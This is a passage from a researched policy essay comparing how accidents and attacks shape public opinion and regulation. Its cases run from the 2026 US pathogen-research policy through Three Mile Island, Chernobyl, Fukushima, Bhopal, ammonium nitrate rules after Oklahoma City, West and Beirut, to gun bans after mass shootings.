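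Researchers must say in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, an independent body must confirm that it does not before an agency can fund it. Scientists who discover during a project that their work may meet the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to report can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents by software, is still allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The select agent rules also still apply.

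### Objections and replies

Scientists disagree about how much the policy prohibits. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, who supports tighter regulation, as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Experts had made a similar complaint about the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The government replies in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that a single clear standard has replaced several complex and subjective ones.

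The text gives the critics some support. "Significant negative societal consequences" can include a surge in hospital admissions, lost trade in a farm commodity or even the spread of dangerous information, and scientists have to predict these before they begin. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a list of named pathogens to an approach based on potential consequences. Such a list is clear but easily goes out of date, as one written in 2018 could not have named the virus that causes COVID-19.

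The American Society for Microbiology raised a different objection, that stopping broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Officials reply that the policy does not ban developing vaccines and treatments, and that it allows faster review in an emergency. But scientists may need to know how a microbe becomes resistant to a drug before they can design a better drug.

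The projects already on hold suggest that the concern about overreach is reasonable. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. A drug-resistant strain could still do serious harm if it escaped, but that is a stronger argument for reviewing such work than for stopping it.

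Some critics see no need for another layer of oversight. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran, who asks what gap a new committee would fill. One answer is that agencies used to have the main role in judging the risks of research they wanted to fund. An outside body has less reason to approve a doubtful project, although federal agencies will set up the new committee.

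Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research of all kinds. The government denies that it intends to impede basic or applied research. Even so, scientists who could lose funding for five years have a reason to avoid permitted work that is close to the policy's limits.

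The policy could also be too narrow, because its ban applies only to federal money. A company or private foundation can still pay for a prohibited experiment, and the government acknowledges that stopping this would require a new law. Rules on synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus, have the same gap. By July 2027, scientists with NIH funding must buy it from suppliers that meet federal screening standards, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that this requirement does not cover other buyers and urges Congress to include them.

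Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell universities how to apply the July policy. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still showed no such guidance from NIH, and the paused projects remained on hold. NIH was also considering comments on a separate draft that would extend its biosafety rules, which date from the early years of genetic engineering, to research with any biological hazard.

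## Nuclear accidents and Bhopal

The laboratory lapses of 2014 helped to halt some virus experiments for three years. Accidents at nuclear power plants have affected opinion and policy for decades, and they are the strongest evidence that an accident can create lasting concern about a technology.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the accident did no apparent harm to anyone's health.

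Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. Their lead grew back to 19 points by August, disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its findings, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The second drop fits Burns and Slovic's assumption that an investigation can prolong concern.

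In three national polls, between 50 and 75 per cent of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event. Yet a week after the accident, 67 per cent called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, slightly more than the previous October. Many Americans apparently accepted that reactors could fail but thought the country needed them anyway. Majorities also accused the operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger, so part of the concern was about the company.

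The commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, blamed people and organisations more than equipment and strongly criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. These plans gave local governments unexpected power. On Long Island, the finished Shoreham plant never operated commercially, largely because the county refused to help plan an evacuation.

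Orders for new nuclear reactors in the United States fell before the Three Mile Island accident, though the accident made a revival harder. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, notes that the last order came in 1978, the year before the accident. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. The accident still often gets the blame for ending nuclear power's growth, and Gallup (2019) writes that it effectively halted expansion, with no new plants constructed for 30 years. However, utilities finished many of the plants they had already started. According to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 44 of the country's 94 reactors began operating in the 1980s.

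Opinion was changing before the accident too. In October 1978 a Harris poll found for the first time that a majority of Americans, 56 per cent, opposed a nuclear plant in their own community. A poll shortly after the accident found almost the same result.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Two workers died that night and another 28 people within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. By mid-2005 scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation, but WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) gives an estimate of up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* reports a later estimate of up to 9,000 that includes less exposed people.

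Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* compares polls from several countries. In West Germany, 52 per cent supported the domestic nuclear programme in 1982, but only 29 per cent did shortly after the accident. A year later, support had recovered by nearly ten points. In Britain, the share who wanted more nuclear power fell from 34 per cent in March 1986 to 18 per cent in May. The United States received little fallout, and opposition there rose by only five points, to 49 per cent.

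The German figures show that people can turn against a technology without feeling that it has harmed them. Only 15 per cent were convinced that the fallout would damage their own health, yet more than 70 per cent wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze it. Renn thought confusion over official advice had made people angry, and that they directed some of this anger at nuclear power. Some could also imagine an accident at home. A quarter of Germans thought an average German reactor was as risky as the one at Chernobyl, although the Soviet design had serious flaws that German reactors did not share.

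Renn expected the change in opinion to last where fallout was heavy or where many people had been undecided. After Three Mile Island, opinion in West Germany, France and Britain had recovered within a year, while Spain and Italy, where many people were undecided, had stayed more sceptical. He compared a settled opinion to an inoculation against bad news. After Chernobyl, his prediction held in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and the government closed the last reactors in 1990.

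American opinion is harder to explain. Rosa wrote in 2001 that Chernobyl had turned ambivalence into firm opposition, and that 60 per cent of Americans still opposed building more nuclear plants in 1999. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa linked much of the growth in opposition to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s, and found that Chernobyl had little effect. If the second account is right, fear of nuclear war caused some of the opposition that seemed to come from the accidents.

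### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people in Japan and knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. The evacuation of some 150,000 people did much more harm, and officials link more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the disruption and stress that followed the disaster.

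Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors, and in 2012 the government decided to abandon nuclear power. It reversed that decision two years later, but The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 33 operable reactors were running again by March 2026. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that support for restarts in Asahi newspaper polls stayed at around 30 per cent for years, reached 38 per cent in 2022 and did not pass half until 2023. The effect on opinion therefore lasted more than a decade, though its size is uncertain because Asahi did not ask this question before the accident.

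In the United States, support for more nuclear power fell from 47 per cent in October 2010 to 39 per cent just after the Fukushima accident, according to SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*. World Nuclear News' *US support for nuclear power remains high* describes a poll for the nuclear industry that found 62 per cent in favour of nuclear energy six months later, slightly fewer than before. Support in Gallup's polls was lowest in 2016, five years after the accident, when oil and gas were cheap.

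Germany's exit from nuclear power is the best-known institutional effect of Fukushima, but it was first planned before the accident. DW (2026) traces the exit to the Green party, which grew out of the protests of the 1970s and gained support after Chernobyl. In government with the Social Democrats, the Greens agreed with energy companies around 2000 to close the last plant by 2021. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then changed course after Fukushima and set a deadline of the end of 2022. The accident thus led Germany to return to roughly its old timetable, and also to close eight reactors almost at once.

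The last three German reactors shut down in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis. Public opinion has since moved towards nuclear power. In a March 2025 poll, 55 per cent of Germans wanted to return to it (Shelton, 2025, *German poll*). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said a year later that he regretted the exit but that reversing it was impossible.

### The recovery in support

By 2025 American support was almost back at its record of 62 per cent, which Gallup had measured in 2010. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* covers the general question of whether people favour nuclear energy, and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) covers whether the country should put more emphasis on it. The other polls in the table show a similar recovery:

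| Question | Earlier low | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US: favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 44% in 2016 | 61% in 2025 |
| US: favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center) | 43% in 2020 | 59% in 2025 |
| US: more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 32% in 2019 | 46% in 2026 |
| Japan: restart reactors (The Star) | 28% in 2013 | 51% in 2026 |

Much of the recovery seems to come from a greater need for electricity that does not depend on imported fuel. Energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the war with Iran disrupted supplies again in 2026. Climate change also matters. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40 per cent mentioned clean or low-carbon energy and only 13 per cent mentioned safety. Technology companies also want nuclear power for AI data centres, and some hope to reopen closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

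Fear has also declined but not disappeared. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found that worries about health, safety and waste had generally eased since 2018. Safety was still the most common reason opponents gave Pew. Gallup (2026) found that 53 per cent of Americans would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area, down from 63 per cent in 2001.

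*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports much higher support, at 77 per cent. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry, and the survey's results include no undecided respondents. One of its experiments suggests that the old fear is still easy to revive. The share of people strongly in favour rose by only three points after they read eight arguments for nuclear power, half of them about safety. A graph about reliability had raised it by 15 points the year before. Bisconti suggests that even reassuring people about safety may remind them of the danger, though the two tests also differed in format.

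### Why one accident suggests another

At Three Mile Island, a faulty valve, misleading instruments and confused operators combined in a way the designers had not prepared for. Other plants also had valves and operators, and nobody could list every other combination of failures that might cause a meltdown. That uncertainty gave the accident its high signal value. After an attack, by contrast, people can often blame a single culprit.

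The expectation of further accidents can grow even as news coverage fades. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) found that people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident kept rising until the end of 1987, more than a year and a half after the explosion. In 1999 half of Americans thought a serious accident at an American plant was likely, the same share as in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999). Yet 60 per cent thought plants had become safer.

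This may be true of nuclear power more than of accidents in general. *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima* (Perko, Turcanu and Gennen, 2012) cites a finding that the public accepted other disasters more readily than Chernobyl, and that the media forgot them sooner. People can also blame an accident on local conditions, such as Soviet design or a tsunami, much as they can blame an attack on one criminal. According to Poortinga (2014), public attitudes after an accident depend partly on whether people blame the technology or specific conditions.

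### Fear of attacks on reactors after 2001

The September 11 plotters had considered nuclear plants as targets, and after the attacks the government sent troops to many of the country's 103 reactors. If an attack could make people fear nuclear power as the accidents had, support for it should have fallen for years.

American support for more use of nuclear power seemed to fall at first after the attacks of September 2001, from 48 per cent in May to 42 per cent in November (Gillespie 2001, *Americans Favor Alternative Energy Methods to Solve Shortages*). Gillespie suggests that the attacks may explain the difference, but the November poll had a margin of error of five points, and the May poll took place during electricity shortages, which probably raised support. In March 2002 support was 45 per cent, almost the same as in March 2001 (Carlson, *Core Opinions*).

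By contrast, another poll, conducted for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute a month after the attacks, found 65 per cent in favour of nuclear energy, then a record, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Support for building more plants was 59 per cent, down from 66 per cent in March but well above the 1999 level. Even on the question most likely to reveal fear, whether people favoured a plant in their own area, Gallup's polls show no lasting effect. Support was 34 per cent in March 2001 and 37 per cent in 2004.

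Security changed much more. The NRC ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces and barriers and to check staff and visitors more strictly. In 2009 it also required companies to show that new reactor designs could withstand the impact of a large airliner. Fear of attacks thus led to rules that made reactors harder to attack, but it did little to weaken the case for nuclear power.

The comparison with the accidents is imperfect because nobody attacked a reactor. A successful attack that released radiation might have turned people against nuclear power as well as against the terrorists. The polls show only that the threat of an attack, when fear of terrorism was very high, changed opinion less than an accident that harmed nobody.

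### Bhopal and the sabotage claim

If people blame the attacker more and the technology less after an attack, a company has a reason to want its accident seen as one. Union Carbide, an American chemical company, argued that sabotage caused the gas leak at Bhopal, the deadliest industrial disaster in history.

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 200 gallons of water entered a tank at a pesticide plant that Union Carbide's subsidiary ran in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that heats up violently in contact with water. Gas escaped over the shantytowns, which stood right beside the plant (French Ministry for Sustainable Development, 2014). The official death toll was several thousand, and some estimates exceed 15,000.

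Investigators disagreed about how the water got in. According to one theory, workers were washing out nearby pipes, and the water leaked through faulty valves into the tank. Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled employee. Kalelkar (1988), who worked for Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm Union Carbide had hired, set out the company's case in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*. He argued that the washing water could not have travelled so far through the pipes, and that someone must have connected a hose directly to the tank.

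The evidence for sabotage was circumstantial. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists disgruntled employees, a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, signs of altered log sheets and a commotion during a tea break. Everyone on the shift disputed the theory. Frightened workers could also have altered the logs to hide a mistake. Prosecutors never charged anyone with sabotage, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of Union Carbide's subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

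Sabotage also would not explain why so much gas reached the city. The plant's refrigeration system, which should have kept the chemical cold, was out of use. IChemE (2019) adds that the flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was disconnected, and that many valves and pipes were in poor condition. Even if a saboteur let the water in, the company's failings would still have left the city without protection.

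Union Carbide had much to gain if people believed its claim of sabotage. IChemE summarises the company's defence as the argument that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. The company could present itself as a victim, as Johnson & Johnson had done with good reason two years earlier. Victims of the leak would have a weaker case for negligence, and other plants that handled the same chemical would look less dangerous. Regulators might also ask for guards and staff checks, which cost less than redesigning a plant or storing less poison.

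The sabotage claim did little to protect Union Carbide. Unlike Johnson & Johnson, the company was responsible for serious faults in its own plant. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1986, in a case about another gas leak, that companies in hazardous industries were liable for the harm their operations caused, even if a stranger was to blame. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, which many survivors considered far too little.

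After Bhopal, people in the United States asked whether a similar disaster could happen there. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia, and in August 1985 a leak of other chemicals there sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store, requires communities to plan for emergencies, and lets the public look up many factories' toxic releases. In 1990 Congress also required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to work out how a worst-case release would affect their neighbours. These duties apply whether the danger comes from an accident or from sabotage.

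## Controls on fertiliser and guns after attacks

Ammonium nitrate, a cheap nitrogen fertiliser, has killed many people in accidents and attacks. In 1947 a ship carrying it caught fire and exploded in the port of Texas City, killing nearly 600 people. Timothy McVeigh used it in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The US government has since tried to keep explosives from bombers and, separately, to make chemical sites safer, but both efforts have largely left out ammonium nitrate.

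### Tagging, sales and security after Oklahoma City

After the bombing, President Clinton asked Congress to require *taggants* in explosives, microscopic coded particles that can survive a blast and help investigators trace the batch. Explosives makers objected to the cost and questioned their safety. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun owners' group, opposed putting them in gunpowder, which some hobbyists buy to load their own ammunition. The 1996 antiterrorism act required a marker that makes plastic explosives easier to detect. For other explosives it only ordered a study, and it left gunpowder out. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council advised against compulsory taggants for the time being, and federal law still does not require them.

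The bombing was a weak argument for taggants because investigators identified the bomber without them. Police arrested McVeigh within 90 minutes for driving without a number plate, and the FBI soon linked him to the bomb through a part from the rented truck.

Congress did not act on sales of the fertiliser until December 2007, when it told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate them to keep it from terrorists. Buyers and sellers would have to register, and the department would check them against the terrorist watch list. The U.S. Code's *Deadlines for Regulations* gave the department six months to propose a rule and a year to finish it. The department's proposal, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), came three years late. The department never issued a final rule, although the deadlines were still in the Code in April 2026.

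Part of the difficulty was deciding what to regulate, because ammonium nitrate comes in many concentrations and forms, and Congress left the department to choose the percentage at which the rule would start to apply. *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department in charge, lists a June 2019 technical assessment by Sandia National Laboratories. CISA took comments on it until September, according to the agency's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*. Farm suppliers also worried about the cost of registering and checking their customers. Bombers had by then shown that they could use other chemicals, so regulating one substance was likely to help less than it would have in 1995. It is uncertain how much each of these factors mattered.

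A wider security programme took effect but has since lapsed. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which Congress authorised in 2006, required sites with dangerous chemicals to report their stocks, and required the riskiest sites to protect those stocks and vet their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July 2023. Four months later, Murray, a CISA official, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. As a result of the lapse, the government stopped vetting people at these sites for links to terrorism, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist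 Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023).

Congress has not revived CFATS, although the compliance company 3E reports that the regulated industry wants it back. The vote of 409 to 1 to extend it suggests that legislators were still worried about terrorism. But the programme had an expiry date, so one senator could end it by objecting to its renewal, whereas the packaging rules introduced after the Tylenol murders stay in force unless someone repeals them.

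### West, Texas: from accident to suspected arson

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. The ammonium nitrate there exploded while firefighters were at the scene, killing 15 people and injuring more than 200.

Politicians and the press mostly discussed the disaster as an accident, but investigators considered from the start that it might be a crime. The Chemical Safety Board (2013), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, told the Senate that the site was treated as a crime scene for about five weeks, and that most of the surviving physical evidence was gone by the end.

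That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve the safety and security of chemical sites. The main result was *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a week before he left office. It revised the EPA's Risk Management Program, the accident-prevention rules for about 12,500 sites that go back to the law Congress passed in 1990 after Bhopal. The revision required refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers to study safer technologies. Companies also had to look for the root causes of accidents, hire outside auditors after serious ones, hold emergency exercises and give the public information about their chemicals on request. The EPA cited West as one of several disasters behind the rule, along with a refinery explosion that killed 15 workers in Texas City in 2005.

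The rule did not cover ammonium nitrate. West Fertilizer was in the programme only because of its ammonia tanks, which withstood the blast, according to the Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. The Chemical Safety Board had recommended action on ammonium nitrate, but EPA replied that it had no immediate plans to take any. A law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases Final RMP Amendments*, called the omission noteworthy because the West explosion had prompted the rule, and explained that EPA was waiting to see what other agencies did.

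Another agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had tried to go further by applying its standard for hazardous manufacturing processes to shops that sold fertiliser. The Agricultural Retailers Association replied that this would cost more than $100 million without making anyone safer. It also pointed out that the standard would cover the ammonia, which had not exploded. The retailers won in court in 2016.

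By then the official explanation of the fire had changed. On 11 May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had set it on purpose. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that investigators had interviewed more than 400 people and ruled out accidental and natural causes, but did not know the motive. According to the ABA Journal's *Fertilizer plant explosion and fire that killed 15 in Texas*, they named no suspect and said the fire was not terrorism. Seven years later ATF (2023) was still offering a $50,000 reward.

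The Chemical Safety Board, which had taken part in the investigation, rejected the finding. Facilities Management Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the board's view that "No evidence of any intentional criminal conduct was found". ATF had reached its conclusion largely by eliminating the alternatives. Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion because most of the evidence is gone and nobody has stood trial. The fire may have been arson, but this is much less certain than McVeigh's guilt.

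### How the arson finding affected the rules

ATF announced its finding eight months before EPA completed the 2017 rule, and EPA mentioned the finding only in a footnote. A group of companies called the RMP Coalition then petitioned the new Trump administration to reopen the rule. According to EPA (2018), the coalition argued that the agency would probably have written a different rule if it had known in time that the fire was intentional. The coalition suggested alternatives, including stronger security at plants and limits on what companies must disclose.

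EPA agreed to reconsider, partly because of the timing of the ATF finding, and delayed the whole rule by 20 months. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the delay in August 2018. The judges noted that EPA had relied on many disasters besides West. They wrote that even if arson mattered for some of the accident-prevention measures, it was irrelevant to the emergency-response measures. Twelve of the 15 people killed in West were volunteer firefighters and other first responders, who would have been in the same danger however the fire began.

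EPA completed its revision the following year. Its fact sheet, EPA (2019), lists the arson finding among the issues the new rule addresses, which makes the finding look more influential than it was. The rule's text, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), gives cost and a lack of data showing that the requirements would prevent accidents as the main reasons for loosening them. EPA expected the changes to save companies about $87 million a year, $70 million of it from dropping the studies of safer technology. It used the arson finding mainly to support releasing less information to the public, because it feared the information might help someone plan an attack.

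The same rule keeps most of the emergency-response measures, on the ground that West and other incidents had shown they were needed. EPA therefore treated the fire as a possible crime when it limited disclosure, but as an accident to learn from when it dealt with firefighters. These aims conflict, because a list of a plant's chemicals is useful to both neighbours and saboteurs. The Chemical Safety Board (2018) had urged EPA not to base any changes on ATF's "flawed findings".

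The Biden administration restored and expanded the 2017 requirements in March 2024, and EPA refused that December to reconsider them. The second Trump administration then proposed changing them in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls the proposal a near-complete reversal. In an entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website, EPA estimates that the change would save companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. The entry gives duplication and unnecessary burden as the reasons and does not mention the fire in West. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the change as a proposal. Over the whole period, changes to the rules have matched changes of party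 in the White House much more closely than they have matched the cause of the fire.

### Beirut and the European rules

On 4 August 2020 a warehouse in the port of Beirut exploded, killing more than 200 people and injuring thousands. Lebanese officials had stored about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate there for almost six years, after a ship carrying it ran into legal trouble. That day President Trump suggested it might have been an attack, but investigators found no good evidence of one.

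Protesters in Lebanon mainly blamed the officials and politicians who had known about the cargo and left it in the middle of a city, rather than the fertiliser itself. The government resigned within a week. Politicians then obstructed the investigating judge, Tarek Bitar, for years. He resumed his work in January 2025. Abroad, the explosion prompted some authorities to check their own stocks. In the Indian city of Chennai, for example, customs officials moved about 700 tonnes away from a residential area.

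The European Union already had rules on *explosives precursors*, ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. The European Commission proposed the first version in 2010, after the Madrid and London bombings, and it applied from 2014. The EU adopted a stricter version in 2019, which took effect in February 2021. The Beirut explosion happened between those dates, in August 2020, so it did not prompt the change. Members of the public may no longer buy ammonium nitrate above a set concentration, but farmers and businesses still can. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

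The European approach avoids some of the problems that held up the American one. It covers a list of chemicals, which makes it harder for bombers to switch to another, and it exempts farmers, who would have had the most reason to oppose it. But bombers can pose as farmers. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, had set up a farm business as cover for buying fertiliser.

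### Dunblane, Port Arthur and Christchurch

After some mass shootings, governments have banned the type of gun that the attacker used within weeks or months:

| Attack | Killed | Time to the ban | What the ban covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Scotland, March 1996 | 17 | 11 months | Most handguns; nearly all the others by the end of 1997 |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | 12 days to a national agreement | Most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns |
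| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 51 | 26 days | Most semi-automatic firearms |
| Las Vegas, United States, October 2017 | 60 | 14 months | Bump stocks, until June 2024 |

In Dunblane, a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen stopped short of recommending an outright ban. The Conservative government nevertheless banned most handguns, and Labour extended the ban after winning the 1997 election. At the time, only about 57,000 people in Britain, or one in a thousand, legally owned a handgun.

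Australia's prime minister, John Howard, was also a conservative, and many farmers who had voted for his coalition owned the rifles he wanted to ban. The states were responsible for gun law, so he threatened a referendum to get their agreement. The government bought back about 650,000 guns. Australia announced another buyback in December 2025, within a week of an attack that killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney.

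New Zealand's parliament passed its ban by 119 votes to one. The lone opponent, David Seymour, leads a party that joined the government in 2023 and has sought looser gun laws. That government still kept the ban when it announced a rewrite of the firearms legislation in November 2025.

### Las Vegas and the bump-stock rule

The gunman in Las Vegas fired at a music festival from a hotel window. Some of his rifles had *bump stocks*, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Few people had heard of them before the attack. Even the NRA called for more regulation, though it wanted ATF to act rather than Congress. ATF had previously decided that bump stocks were legal. In December 2018 the Trump administration reclassified them as machine guns, which federal law already restricted tightly, and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in.

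Senator Dianne Feinstein had warned that a ban made by regulation, without a new law, would be challenged in court. Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, surrendered two bump stocks and sued. On 14 June 2024, in *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet the legal definition of a machine gun, so ATF had exceeded its authority. The Court based its decision on the wording of the statute, not on the Second Amendment right to own guns. Justice Samuel Alito added that Congress could change the law. Senate Democrats tried to do so within days, but a Republican senator's objection blocked them. The ruling ended the federal ban, but more than a dozen states have their own.

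### Bills and laws after American mass shootings

States make most American gun law. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) examines legislation in all 50 states from 1990 to 2014. The data include more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws, according to Poliquin's article in The Conversation, *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*. The researchers classified laws by whether they loosened restrictions, tightened them, did both or did neither.

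They then compared changes in legislation in the year after a mass shooting between states that had one and states that did not. This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the shooting. It may also understate the effect of the most famous attacks, since a massacre such as the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut can prompt legislation in every state.

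A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in its state by about 15 per cent over the following year. States averaged roughly 16 such bills a year, so this means two or three extra bills. Each death in a mass shooting had dozens of times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide. This comparison does not isolate the effect of intent, because ordinary homicides are usually deliberate too.

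Where Republicans controlled the legislature, however, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on any gun laws under Democratic legislatures. States passed fewer than three gun laws of all kinds in an average year, so the doubling probably amounts to about one extra law.

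Legislators who loosen gun laws after an attack may still be concerned about the risk. Someone who fears the attacker more than the gun may want teachers or churchgoers to be able to shoot back. Others see no reason to restrict guns if doing so would not have stopped the attack. Senator Ted Cruz argued this after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. The study measures legislation, though, not what legislators or voters feared.

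Public opinion does not explain the pattern well either. Poliquin noted after the Uvalde shooting that national polls showed majority support for a ban on assault weapons, yet none of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures had one. Some local governments resisted when states tightened their laws. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states passed "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions against enforcing them.

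Accidental shootings kill around 500 Americans a year, usually more than public mass shootings do, but get much less attention. Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of other dangerous products, from regulating guns. The main legal response to accidents has come from the states. In 1989, after a series of shootings by children who had found loaded guns, Florida made it a crime to leave a loaded gun within a child's reach, and many states have followed. These laws regulate storage, as do many of the safety rules for ammonium nitrate. After attacks, governments have paid more attention to who can buy the gun or fertiliser and whether it should be sold at all.

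### Why some instruments come under control

Substitutes can strengthen or weaken the case for a ban. Most British target shooters used handguns as a hobby rather than for a living, and after the handgun ban they could take up rifles or air pistols instead. But a rule on ammonium nitrate alone was harder to justify because bombs can also be made from other chemicals.

The legal right to own guns does not by itself determine whether controls succeed. It did not prevent a federal ban on many assault weapons from 1994 to 2004, and the bump-stock rule failed because of the wording of a statute. The rule on fertiliser sales never took effect, even though nobody has a constitutional right to fertiliser. The right to own guns may matter more indirectly, by giving gun owners a cause to organise around and a reason to expect to win in court.

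A workable definition of what to control mattered for both guns and fertiliser. New Zealand's parliament could write a new category of banned weapons into law, whereas ATF had to fit bump stocks into a 1930s definition of machine guns. The Department of Homeland Security had the authority to regulate fertiliser, but spent years considering which mixtures to cover.

Gun owners seem to have the most influence when they are numerous and belong to the governing party's base. About a third of American adults say they own a gun, while one in a thousand Britons had a legal handgun in 1996. But leaders can sometimes defy such voters, as Howard did with his ban, and American Republicans have occasionally done so too. In February 2018, a 19-year-old killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, with a rifle he had bought legally. Three weeks later, despite the NRA's objections, the state's Republican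 governor signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21.

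## Cyberattacks from WannaCry to Colonial Pipeline, and the CrowdStrike outage

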